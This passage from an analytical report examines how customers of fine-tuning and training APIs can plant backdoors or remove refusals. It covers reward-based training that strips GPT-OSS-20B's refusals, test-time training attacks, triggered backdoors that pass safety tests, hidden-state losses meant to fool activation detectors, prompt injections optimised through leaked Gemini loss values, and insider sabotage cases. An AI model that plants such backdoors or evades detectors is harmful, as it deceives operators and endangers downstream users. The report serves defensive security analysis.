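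The chain-rule formula also limits custom losses, because the gradient of any loss the customer writes is a weighted sum of the gradients of individual log-probabilities. The customer can choose the tokens and the weights, but can't add a term for anything else inside the model.

Tinker's and Fireworks' custom-loss calls don't let a loss directly target hidden states, the activations inside the model's layers, because they neither supply activations as inputs to the loss nor accept derivatives with respect to them. An attacker might want to make a model's activations on triggered inputs resemble its activations on clean ones, so that a detector that examines activations would find nothing unusual. Training on log-probabilities changes the activations only as a side effect, which the customer can't control through these calls.

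A custom training job has no such limit, and it also changes what the operator can inspect.

| | Custom loss on a training API | Custom training job |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss can use | Log-probabilities of the tokens the customer sends | Log-probabilities, activations, weights and gradients |
| Where triggered inputs appear | In requests to the operator | Possibly only in the job's memory |
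| What the operator could inspect | Tokens and token weights at every step | The submitted code, and the running job |
| What stays out of its sight | The loss function | Any code or data the job never brings to its machines |

The limit applies to training on the operator's machines. Tinker customers could download their weights and continue training elsewhere with a loss that uses activations.

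A custom loss adds little for a simple backdoor. The blind attack's combined loss, α₀ ℓ_m + α₁ ℓ_b, is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. If α₀ and α₁ are fixed, a customer can get the same result from the built-in cross-entropy by giving ordinary tokens one weight and tokens in triggered examples another. The procedure for custom losses relies on the server accepting such weights. An operator that withdrew custom losses but kept weighted cross-entropy would therefore do almost nothing to prevent this attack.

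A custom loss adds convenience and some flexibility. It can compare several answers at once, or change the token weights according to the model's current performance. It doesn't let the user run the multiple-gradient method from the blind attack, because that method needs the full gradient of each objective with respect to the model's weights, and in the documented procedure those gradients stay on the server.

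### Why reward functions are more flexible

Some planted behaviours, such as the favourable summaries in *Spinning Language Models*, have no single correct output to train towards. That attack had to feed its judge model a blend of possible words so that the gradient could pass through. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because the reward function scores a finished answer and training needs only the score. The judge can therefore be any program or model.

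Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the method calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Apart from some terms that keep training stable, the loss is then cross-entropy on the model's own answers, weighted by their advantages. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 9, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the first answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely, regardless of which quality earned the 9.

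A reward function usually has access to the prompt as well as the answer. It could therefore score answers to ordinary prompts for quality and answers to triggered prompts for the attacker's chosen behaviour, which would be the reinforcement-learning counterpart of a two-part loss. The operator would see the prompts, answers and scores, but the scoring code could stay with the customer, as with a custom loss.

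Reinforcement learning, however, can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If all four answers in a group are refusals and get the same low reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. An attacker who wants behaviour the model never shows would first have to teach it with examples.

### The harmful-training experiments on Tinker

Two groups of researchers have used Tinker to train models for harmful behaviour. Both were testing whether a customer could remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous or illegal requests.

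Huang and colleagues used a reward function to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to favor more harmful answers. Tinker's library has the customer write two functions, one that supplies prompts and one that scores the answers. The researchers drew prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, and used a model that scored more harmful answers higher. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, then used a different model, Qwen3-8B, to rate the harmfulness of its answers from before and after the training on three sets of requests.

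The average harmful score rose from 5.34 to 53.00 on BeaverTails, from 0.17 to 67.69 on AdvBench and from 0.25 to 79.20 on HarmBench. The paper reports the overall effect as a 66.42 per cent increase, but this figure is a difference in points and is slightly too large. It compares the final average across all three benchmarks, 66.63, with a starting average of 0.21 that leaves out BeaverTails. With BeaverTails included, the starting average is 1.92 and the rise is 64.7 points, which still supports the conclusion that the model had lost most of its refusals.

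The reward function scored only the final answers, but the reasoning the model wrote before each answer also changed, from planning to refuse to planning to comply. The trained model also gave instructions for a type of software attack that Huang and colleagues could not find in the training data. In a separate demonstration, they trained Inkling-Small, one of Thinking Machines Lab's own models, and connected it to a coding tool. The model refused to write an exploit for a known Linux vulnerability before training, but wrote one afterwards. They estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20.

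The exact Tinker scores are uncertain because Huang and colleagues tested only one model there and did not repeat the runs, although they did in their later tests. They also do not name the model that supplied the rewards on Tinker. In the later tests, Qwen3-8B supplied both the rewards and the final ratings. If the same was true on Tinker, part of the increase could reflect the trained model learning what Qwen3-8B rates as harmful.

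The researchers ran those later tests on their own system because the defence they were testing requires changes on the operator's side. The tests also showed that a model can learn a useful task at the same time, which the Tinker experiment had left open. About a fifth of the prompts were harmful, and the rest came from a card game that requires simple arithmetic. Without the defence, a small vision-language model's harmful score on BeaverTails rose from 6.75 to 28.6, while its accuracy at the game reached 91.9 per cent. A customer could therefore present a legitimate product from a training job that also weakened the model's refusals.

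In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski studied a technique that adjusts a model's weights for a few training steps just before it answers a question, then discards the changes. No operator sold this as a service, so they used Tinker. They needed no custom reward and used the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

They tested 50 harmful requests on two open models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, with three kinds of training data. The first was only the text of the test request. The second was five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant reply. The third was the test request with such an opening. None of the data contained a complete harmful answer. The model produced ten answers to each request, and Llama 3 70B judged whether they were harmful.

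The paper calls its measure an attack success rate, although no trigger is involved. The table gives the share of all answers that were harmful, then the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

| Model | Training data | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | The request alone | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Five other requests with compliant openings | 17.8% / 56% | 0.2% / 2% |
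| Qwen3 8B | The request with a compliant opening | 46.2% / 86% | 69.2% / 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | The request alone | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Five other requests with compliant openings | 26.0% / 86% | 81.0% / 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | The request with a compliant opening | 39.6% / 88% | 67.6% / 98% |

With fewer than five steps the attack failed. Antonelli and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $2 at Tinker's published prices.

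The second figure in each cell is more alarming, but it is based on giving the attacker ten chances. It is the right measure for someone who needs a single harmful answer. The first figure, which never exceeded 81 per cent, matters more to someone relying on the model to misbehave every time.

Oddly, success for Qwen3 8B with five other requests fell from 56 to 2 per cent as training continued. When Antonelli and colleagues trained the same model on their own machines, this attack worked on every request after five steps and again after ten. They reused those local settings on Tinker without adjusting them, and the results did not carry over reliably. The model may have learned the short openings too well and stopped producing meaningful answers. The researchers had seen this happen elsewhere, and they counted meaningless output as safe. Their standard judge had classed all 50 of the meaningless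 outputs they collected as harmful, so the results would have looked stronger without this check.

Both experiments measured how much training weakened the models' refusals, and neither involved a backdoor that activates only on a trigger. The models gave harmful answers to anyone who asked for them, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed the change. One experiment changed the reward and the other changed only the data, so neither tested a custom loss function.

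### Tests with a real trigger

No one appears to have published an experiment on planting a triggered backdoor through Tinker's or Fireworks' training API. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on researchers' own machines and from a dataset-upload service.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. They added 200 poisoned prompts to the training set, about 2 per cent of the data on average, without changing the checking program. Each poisoned prompt combined a trigger, a harmful request and an ordinary task. A model that refused the request also stopped before solving the task, so only a model that complied and then solved the task earned a reward.

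The attack depends on the model occasionally giving harmful answers during training. Guo and colleagues sampled many answers from safety-trained models and found that some were harmful. The reward then made such answers more common.

The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and programming. With the trigger present, the backdoored models gave harmful answers between 60.5 and 76.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 to 25.8 per cent for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the two groups' safety scores differed by at most 0.6 points and their scores on ordinary tasks by at most 1.4.

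This meets both conditions for a backdoor and shows that reinforcement learning can plant one even when the attacker has no control over the reward. A customer who writes the reward function has more control. However, the experiment used an open training framework called verl, and given the gap between local and hosted results for Qwen3 8B, the same percentages may not appear on a commercial service.

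Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, planted a backdoor through a commercial service. They uploaded a dataset to OpenAI's fine-tuning API in which a particular string accompanied insecure code. The resulting model passed general safety tests but reliably misbehaved when the string was present. In an illustration in the paper, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model gives harmful answers to 4 per cent of the requests in a standard benchmark, and to 57 per cent when the tester adds a trigger to each request.

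A triggered backdoor on a training API is very likely possible, because a Tinker customer can supply the same kind of poisoned examples and also set the weight of every token. Nobody seems to have measured how much a custom loss or reward would improve the backdoor over poisoned examples alone.

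## What do intermediate outputs add to an attacker's power?

Intermediate outputs help an attacker who can already influence the training, who can use them to check whether that influence is working. They can also reveal facts about the base model that its supplier meant to keep private, which helps with other kinds of attack. But a customer who could see every activation and had to accept the operator's data, loss function and training settings could not plant a backdoor, because reading outputs doesn't change the model.

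### What each output reveals

A customer can use the loss value to see whether the model is getting closer to whatever the loss rewards. If the batch mixes ordinary and poisoned examples, though, a falling average doesn't show which kind the model is learning. Some dataset-upload services return loss values. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes one such service for Gemini, Google's family of language models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it lists the training loss and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, both updated while the job runs. Customers who supply a separate validation set can get the same figures for that set.

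Log-probabilities are more informative than sampled replies because there is one for every token. Suppose an attacker wants a particular reply to triggered prompts, and training has raised its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. An attacker who sampled 20 replies would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it, and might conclude that the training had failed. The reply's log-probability would have risen from −9.2 to −4.6, which shows clear progress.

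A checkpoint is a working model, so the customer can send it prompts with and without the trigger and count how often the backdoor behavior appears. Google's service gives each intermediate checkpoint its own endpoint, an address where the customer can send prompts. A downloaded checkpoint reveals more than any other output, because the customer can also run it on their own hardware and calculate the loss, log-probabilities, activations and gradients for any input.

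Activations show how the model represents an input. An attacker can compare the activations for triggered and clean inputs to see whether the triggered ones stand out in a way a detector could find. With separate gradients for the main task and the backdoor, an attacker can also tell whether the two conflict, which is information the multiple-gradient method from the blind attack requires.

| Output | Dataset-upload fine-tuning | Training API | Custom training job |
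|---|---|---|---|
| Loss values | Yes, on Google's Gemini service | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | Not among Google's listed metrics | Yes, for the tokens the customer sends | Yes |
| Checkpoints | Yes, to test on the operator's service | Yes; Tinker also allows downloads | Yes, usually to download |
| Activations | Not listed | Not through the custom-loss calls | Yes, if the customer's code records them |
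| Gradients | Not listed | They stay on the server | Yes, if the customer's code records them |

AWS has a ready-made tool, SageMaker Debugger, for recording the most detailed outputs. It saves tensors (arrays of numbers) from a running job, which AWS says include weights, gradients and biases. It is meant for finding faults, such as gradients that have become too small to train the model. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Debugger*, the tool closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

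The closure of Debugger does little to reduce an attacker's power. AWS's *Debugger availability change* directs customers to TensorBoard, a tool for charting what happens during training, to analyse gradients, activations and weights. Customers who write their own training code can also save these values without either tool.

### From a blind attack to an observed one

A blind attacker writes the altered loss once and never learns how well it worked. A customer can train for a while, measure the model on clean and triggered inputs, change the loss weights α₀ and α₁ if necessary, and continue from the current checkpoint or an earlier one.

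Suppose three successive checkpoints from one run have clean accuracies of 91, 91 and 87 per cent, and attack success rates of 55, 94 and 99 per cent. An attacker who can't access the intermediate checkpoints gets only the third model, whose lower accuracy might lead somebody to investigate. An attacker who tested all three would probably keep the second.

These measurements need few prompts. If the true success rate is 90 per cent, a test on 100 triggered prompts has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish the first checkpoint from the second.

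An attack's success can change quickly during real training. In Antonelli and colleagues' Tinker experiments, one attack on Qwen3 8B almost stopped working between the fifth and tenth steps, so an attacker who tested the model at both steps would have kept the earlier version.

Nobody appears to have compared the same backdoor attack with and without intermediate outputs. They probably help an attacker most when each training run is expensive. For a small job, a customer can get similar feedback by finishing the run, testing the model and starting again. Hiding every intermediate output would therefore make the attack slower and more expensive but would not prevent it, because customers must be able to use the finished model.

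### Training the hidden state directly

An attacker can also include activations in the loss, to train both the model's internal representation of a triggered input and its output. *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) does this with Vision Mamba, a type of image classifier that splits an image into patches and processes them in order. As it does so, it updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the patches so far, and it classifies the image from the final hidden state.

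The full loss adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a backdoor loss on triggered images:

ℓ_b = L(f(T(x)), y*) + λ ‖s(T(x)) − h*‖²

The first term is the same backdoor loss as in the blind attack. In the second, s(T(x)) is the final hidden state for the triggered image, h* is the average final hidden state for clean images of the target class, and λ sets how much this term counts. (Wu and Zhang's printed formula has the clean image and its correct label in the first term, which contradicts their own description and is presumably a slip.)

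Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, with s(T(x)) = (5, 5), and the average for the target class is h* = (2, 1). The squared distance between them is 3² + 4² = 25. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is 2(s − h*) = (6, 8), which points directly away from h*. Training moves against the gradient, so this term pulls the hidden state towards h*.

Without the added term, training makes little further change once the model confidently gives the attacker's label. With it, training continues until the model's intermediate outputs for the triggered image also resemble those for a typical member of the target class. In principle, this would make the backdoor harder for a detector that examines activations to find, but Wu and Zhang did not test one. The three defences they tried alter the image by dropping patches, shuffling patches or compressing the file. The attack success rate stayed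 above 98 per cent against each.

The paper reports tests of the attack on three small Mamba or Mamba-derived models and on ResNet-18, an older kind of image classifier. On two image datasets, attack success rates ranged from 98.0 to 99.98 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points. For Vision Mamba, the success rates were 99.8 and 99.9 per cent, and clean accuracy barely changed. The paper's text puts success above 99.8 per cent on all datasets, but its table contradicts this.

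Wu and Zhang never ran the attack without the hidden-state term, so it is unclear how much that term contributed. Much of the attack's success may come from their trigger, a faint pattern spread across the whole image and built from the frequencies that most disturbed the model's predictions. They remeasured the model's sensitivity to different frequencies and rebuilt the trigger as training went on, so the attack also relied on feedback from the model.

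Wu and Zhang assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, including the data and the loss, and can access internal values. A customer with a custom training job has that control, but a training API customer doesn't. The experiments also provide little evidence about large language models, which write long answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Such a model has no obvious target class from which to calculate h*.

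### What Gemini's training loss gave away

The clearest evidence that a reported training metric can leak useful information comes from an attack that planted no backdoor. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini to improve prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model follow the attacker instead.

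An attacker can improve a prompt injection by automatic search, changing parts of the text and keeping the changes that bring the model closer to the desired output. The search works better with more access to the model. If the attacker sees only the model's answers, most small changes seem to fail equally. Log-probabilities show which changes helped, and gradients also help the attacker choose what to change next. The Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, but its fine-tuning service returned a loss closely related to them.

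Training loss normally describes a model that is changing as it trains. The researchers submitted candidate injections as training examples with a step size so small that the weights barely changed, so the reported loss measured the original model. The measurement was imperfect because it included an unknown amount that depended on the input. It matched the log-probabilities almost perfectly for long outputs and less well for short ones, but it was good enough to guide the search.

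Labunets and colleagues tested 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta. Their attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model followed the injected instructions. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

| Injection tested | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the benchmark | 42.5% | 27.5% |
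| After a search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| After a search guided by the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The paper's headline success rates of 65 to 82 per cent include successes that did not depend on the leaked loss. The loss added about 21 percentage points over the control on each model, slightly more than half of the total improvement. The researchers kept the best version they found of each injection, which probably raised the scores somewhat, but the control had the same advantage.

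Injections developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash using the loss also worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.0 per cent of the time. Those from the random search worked 85.5 per cent of the time, so using the loss made little difference to how well the injections transferred.

The attack was cheap but slow. Each injection required 90 fine-tuning requests, which took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for these requests at the time, and other costs totaled less than $10 across all the attacks.

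### Google's response and the trade-off

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025 Google set a minimum learning rate (the step size), which rules out training runs that leave the model effectively unchanged. At the same time it set a minimum batch size of four, so each reported loss covers several examples and an attacker can no longer match it to a single candidate.

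A month later the interface lost its last tunable model. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* attributes this to the retirement of Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 and does not mention the attack. In November 2025 the page still said Google planned to restore fine-tuning there. Customers can still tune Gemini models through Google's enterprise platform, where they can raise or lower the recommended learning rate. Google Cloud's guide does not state a minimum rate or say whether the April 2025 restrictions apply.

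Labunets and colleagues argue that usefulness and security inherently conflict, because the detailed metrics and control over settings that developers need to train a model well also help attackers. The researchers therefore doubt that restricting the settings can work as a general defence. For example, small learning rates often make training more stable, so a high minimum rate would hurt honest customers.

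In this case the conflict looks milder than Labunets and colleagues suggest. Nobody who wants a fine-tuned model needs a learning rate so small that the model stays the same, so Google could forbid such rates with almost no effect on honest customers. The minimum batch size does restrict customers, though only modestly for most jobs. OpenAI also began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers had not reported anything to OpenAI and did not know why it made the change. They do not report repeating the attack under Google's limits or measuring how those limits affect customers, so both the security benefit and the burden on customers remain uncertain.

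The trade-off is harder to avoid on a training API, because DPO and similar losses require log-probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities protects little if the base model has open weights, since anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and calculate the same values privately. An operator has more reason to restrict these outputs when the base model's weights are secret.

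## Who counts as a malicious user, and what can an insider do?

An operator that limits what customers can see treats the customer as a possible attacker. Much of the research on backdoors instead assumes that the customer needs protection. Authors have used "user", and even "malicious user", for several different parties, and a defence built against one of them may do nothing against the others.

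### One word for several people

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) treats the user as the victim. The user sends a model design and training data to an outside trainer, who returns a backdoored model. For protection, the user measures the model's accuracy on test examples the trainer has never seen.

Work on fine-tuning services treats the user as the attacker. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who uploads a dataset to a company's fine-tuning service to weaken the model's refusals. The operator defends against this, partly because it may be legally liable for what the model does. The customer can't change the loss function or the training procedure, so the description fits dataset-upload fine-tuning but not a training API.

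A malicious user can also attack another user of the service by stealing their model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, use the phrase for someone who queries a model that another customer trained and charges for, and who builds a copy from the answers. The copy saves the thief the fee for each query, and may also help them recover private training data or write spam that a filter will miss. In a test on Amazon's service, the researchers copied a simple digit-recognising model of their own with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

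*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system for recording each step in a model's production. It uses "malicious users" only for people who attack a finished model through the inputs they send it, and it leaves those attacks out of scope. Otherwise it assumes that people who use models can be trusted. The potential attackers it considers are training services, the sites that distribute models, and "artifact producers", meaning whoever creates the datasets and models. A Tinker customer seems to be both a trusted user of the base model and an untrusted producer of the fine-tuned one.

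These differences affect which defences make sense. A certificate showing that the operator ran the training exactly as requested would help the user Gu and colleagues describe, but would not stop a customer who requested a backdoor. Checking the customer's identity and data might stop that customer, but not a dishonest operator.

### Four questions to ask instead

Four questions describe a case more precisely than the word "user" does:

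- Who controls the training job?
- What can that person see while it runs?
- Whom do they deceive?
- Who holds the trigger, meaning who knows it and can get it into the model's input?

*BadNets* describes a trainer who controls the job, sees everything except the private test examples, deceives the user and holds the trigger. Tramèr and colleagues describe theft rather than a backdoor attack, because nobody interferes with the training and there is no trigger.

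The question about deception matters most when a customer trains a model that only they will use. Suppose a novelist fine-tunes a writing assistant so that a code word makes it reply in her villain's voice. She is the only person affected and has deceived nobody, so the code word is a private feature.

The answer changes if the customer wants to get past the operator's checks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini got a backdoor past general safety tests. A customer who planted a similar backdoor would deceive the operator, even if nobody else ever used the model.

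Whether the customer counts as a malicious user also depends on whether they pass the model on. If the planted behaviour is harmful and the customer sells the model, publishes it or installs it at work, the people who rely on it become victims. This could happen years after the training, without any change to the weights.

Sometimes the defender holds the trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe an existing defence, BackdoorAlign, in which the operator mixes safety examples containing a secret trigger into the customer's training data. The operator then adds the same trigger to later prompts to switch the model's refusals back on. The mechanism is very close to a backdoor, but the operator uses it to protect the model against customers who try to remove the refusals. Honest customers won't know about the trigger either, unless the operator tells them.

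### How the parties compare

The table compares the organisation that buys the training, an insider there, and the other parties who might plant a backdoor. The entries for skill and exposure are judgements based on each party's access, because too few cases are known to measure either.

| Party | Access | Skill needed | Likely motive | Main victim | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, acting as an organisation | Training data, and on some services the loss or reward | Low with poisoned examples, moderate with a custom loss | Getting past the operator's checks; selling a compromised model | The operator, or whoever receives the model | Moderate: the operator has account records and may keep the requests |
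| Insider at the customer | The same, plus knowledge of the company's own tests and sometimes the power to approve the model | The same | Private gain, rivalry, grievance | The employer and its downstream users | High if colleagues review the work, low if one person trains and approves |
| Operator, or an insider there | The machines, stored data and weights of many customers | High: they must alter a job or a model without the customer noticing | Espionage, payment by a third party | Customers | Low for any one job, because customers can't inspect the machines |
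| Model supplier, or an insider there | The base model, before the customer's work begins | High: the backdoor has to survive the customer's own training | Influence over many later products | Everyone who builds on the model | Low at first, but higher if many people study the published weights |
| Outsider | None at first; they need a way in through data, software or a login | Depends on the route | Theft, extortion, espionage | The customer or the operator | Depends on the route; investigators may find the intrusion but not the person |

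The skill entry for operators reflects work such as *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) wrote backdoors directly into a model's weights without any training. They name SageMaker among the services to which customers outsource training, and a dishonest operator could use the technique on a customer's finished model.

An insider at the customer needs none of this, because they have the customer's full control over the training. The colleagues whom a backdoor would harm are also the most likely to trust the insider's work.

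### Where these attackers fit in NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, which classify or estimate things, NIST (2025) lists six capabilities. It treats generative models separately, but the six are still a useful checklist for an engineer who works for a customer.

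| Capability | What it means | Dataset-upload fine-tuning | Training API | Custom training job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker can't choose the answers attached to poisoned examples | No such restriction | No such restriction | No such restriction |
| Source code control | Changing the code of the learning algorithm | No, apart from a reward function on some services | The loss and the order of the steps | The whole training program |
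| Model control | Changing the model's weights | Only through training | Only through training, unless the service allows downloads | Yes |
| Query access | Sending inputs and reading the outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing data control | Changing the inputs that the finished model receives | Depends on the engineer's job | Depends on the engineer's job | Depends on the engineer's job |

Source code control is the capability closest to writing a custom loss, although the fit is imperfect. NIST's examples are of an attacker tampering with code that other people rely on, such as a random number generator or a third-party library, whereas a customer who writes their own loss is using the service as the operator intended. The taxonomy covers what an attacker controls, not whether they had permission, so it doesn't distinguish an engineer who deceives others from an honest one with the same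 access.

Some backdoors can be triggered without the attacker controlling the model's inputs. NIST also describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because somebody has to put the trigger into the input. But the film-review backdoor activated on the name "Ed Wood", which ordinary reviewers would write on their own. An insider usually knows which names and phrases turn up in the company's work, so they may not need to touch the inputs either.

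In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev lists a further goal, misuse, which means deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its use. A customer who hides harmful behaviour from the operator's safety test fits this description. An insider who hides a backdoor from their employer fits NIST's older category of integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a model produce wrong outputs.

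### What an insider at the customer can do

The employee who trains the stock-ordering model at Northwind, the fictional distributor, might have a private arrangement with one supplier and want the model to order slightly too much from it. The supplier's name would be the trigger, and it already appears in the data.

The employee controls every step from the training data to deployment. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, points out that insiders already have legitimate access, so they don't need the elaborate intrusions that outsiders do.

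An insider can also have an advantage that the trainer in *BadNets* lacks, which is control over the test. Northwind's employee compares the new model with the base model on 20 other products. If the employee chooses those products, they can leave out everything from the favoured supplier. Even a fair test of this size would be weak. If 1 per cent of products come from that supplier and a colleague picks 20 at random, the chance that none of them is affected is

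0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

With 300 products the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but the colleague would still have to notice that one order was slightly too large. An accuracy score averaged over all the products would hardly change.

An employee who works alone can simply poison the training examples, but a custom loss is useful when someone else reviews the dataset. The employee can show colleagues a clean dataset and have the training program create the triggered examples just before it sends them to the operator.

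On a training API, this splits the evidence between two companies. Northwind has the clean dataset, while the operator has any record of the triggered examples. The operator has no particular reason to think that the employee and the company want different things. To uncover the backdoor, someone would have to compare the requests the operator received with the dataset Northwind approved.

Insiders also face risks that other attackers don't. Few people could have trained the model, so an investigation would start with a short list of suspects. The training job also runs under an account that the company can trace.

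### The ByteDance intern and the deleted files

The best-known case of an insider interfering with AI training involves Tian Keyu, an intern in 2024 at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance accused him of altering code to disrupt colleagues' model training. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company dismissed him that August. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan in compensation and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

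ByteDance called rumours of millions of dollars in damage and more than 8,000 affected graphics processors "seriously exaggerated". The company said the interference affected one research project and no commercial products, according to *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730.

The court found that Tian had broken his contract, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*). He had to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan, one-sixteenth of the compensation it had sought, and forfeited all his wages.

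Both reports draw on Bloomberg's coverage, but they differ on Tian's motive. 聯合新聞網 reports that he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. According to am730, he wanted the computing power for himself and thought his colleagues' projects were less valuable than his own. Investors later put about $30 million into an AI laboratory he founded.

None of these reports describes a trigger or a hidden behaviour, although people online called the incident "model poisoning". Tian stopped other people's training from working properly, which is sabotage. A backdoored model would have had to perform well enough for colleagues to adopt it. The case still shows that a junior employee with ordinary access could interfere with training code.

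A second case is more destructive and even less like a backdoor. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what Chinese prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. In the summer of 2024, a technology company told an engineer's department three times to move its files off a group of servers before it lost permission to use them. In September, the engineer logged in with his old password and ordered the system to delete another department's files. By the time maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, it had deleted 89 terabytes, including training data and models the company had developed itself.

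A court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He appealed and lost.

### Which motives have documented cases

Both Chinese cases involved competition for computing power. The engineer had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on his employer's machines, and prosecutors concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. This motive leads naturally to sabotage, because the insider wants the machines and doesn't care what other people's models do.

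Reese and colleagues also list insiders accused of theft. Former Tesla engineers were accused of taking code from the company's Autopilot system to a Chinese firm, a Google employee was charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start his own company, and Yahoo sued an engineer over source code. ByteDance's intern is the only person on the list accused of tampering with a model.

Espionage overlaps with theft when the information goes to a foreign competitor. A spy might also want to tamper with the model, and would have good reason to prefer a backdoor to sabotage because the target would keep using the model. Reese and colleagues list no such incident.

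Fraud is the motive best suited to a backdoor. Northwind's employee would profit from every inflated order while the model stayed in use, and a small, conditional change would be less likely to be noticed than a large one. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that producers might compromise a model for profit or to avoid regulation, but they present this as a threat to plan for. None of the insider cases described here involved fraud through a trained model.

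There is little evidence on grievance as a motive. am730 reports that Tian described his own behaviour as answering violence with violence, which suggests that he felt wronged, though his main aim seems to have been to get computing power. An employee who only wanted revenge would probably find deleting files quicker than training a backdoor, but a backdoor might appeal to someone who wanted the damage to appear only after they had left.

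Someone outside the company could coerce an employee with access by threatening or pressuring them. This is plausible but also has no documented case here. It would be hard to prevent through hiring checks, because the employee may have had no bad intentions when they joined.

### Malice, carelessness and stolen accounts

A model can become dangerous without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on several datasets and measured how often it complied with harmful requests afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5 per cent.

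| Training data | After 5 passes through the data | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| Database code | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Deliberately harmful examples | 95.5% | 100% |

An engineer who trained for too long on useful, harmless code could therefore end up with a model that complied with almost half of harmful requests. The effect depends on the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's compliance rose from 23.6 per cent to 62.4 per cent after training on the same code.

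This kind of damage appears without a trigger, so an ordinary safety test would find it. A flaw that appears only when the input contains one narrow feature looks more suspicious, but it doesn't prove malice either. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger, and it may not be possible to tell from the model alone whether the flaw was planted.

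Investigators therefore have to look at how the flaw got there. A training program that adds one supplier's name to examples and changes the correct answers is hard to explain as an accident. Messages can be equally revealing. The deleted files could not have shown what the Beijing engineer intended. He claimed that he had deleted them because he thought nobody needed them, but more than a month after the deletion he had written to his acquaintance that he would dare to do it again.

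Logs can also point to the wrong person, because they record which account was used and not who was using it. An outsider with a stolen password would look to the operator like the engineer who owns it. Before treating the engineer as an insider, a company would need other evidence, such as which computer sent the requests and whether the engineer was working at the time. In the Beijing case, by contrast, a valid login did not mean legitimate access, because the engineer's own password still worked on servers he no longer had permission to use.

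### How realistic the threat is

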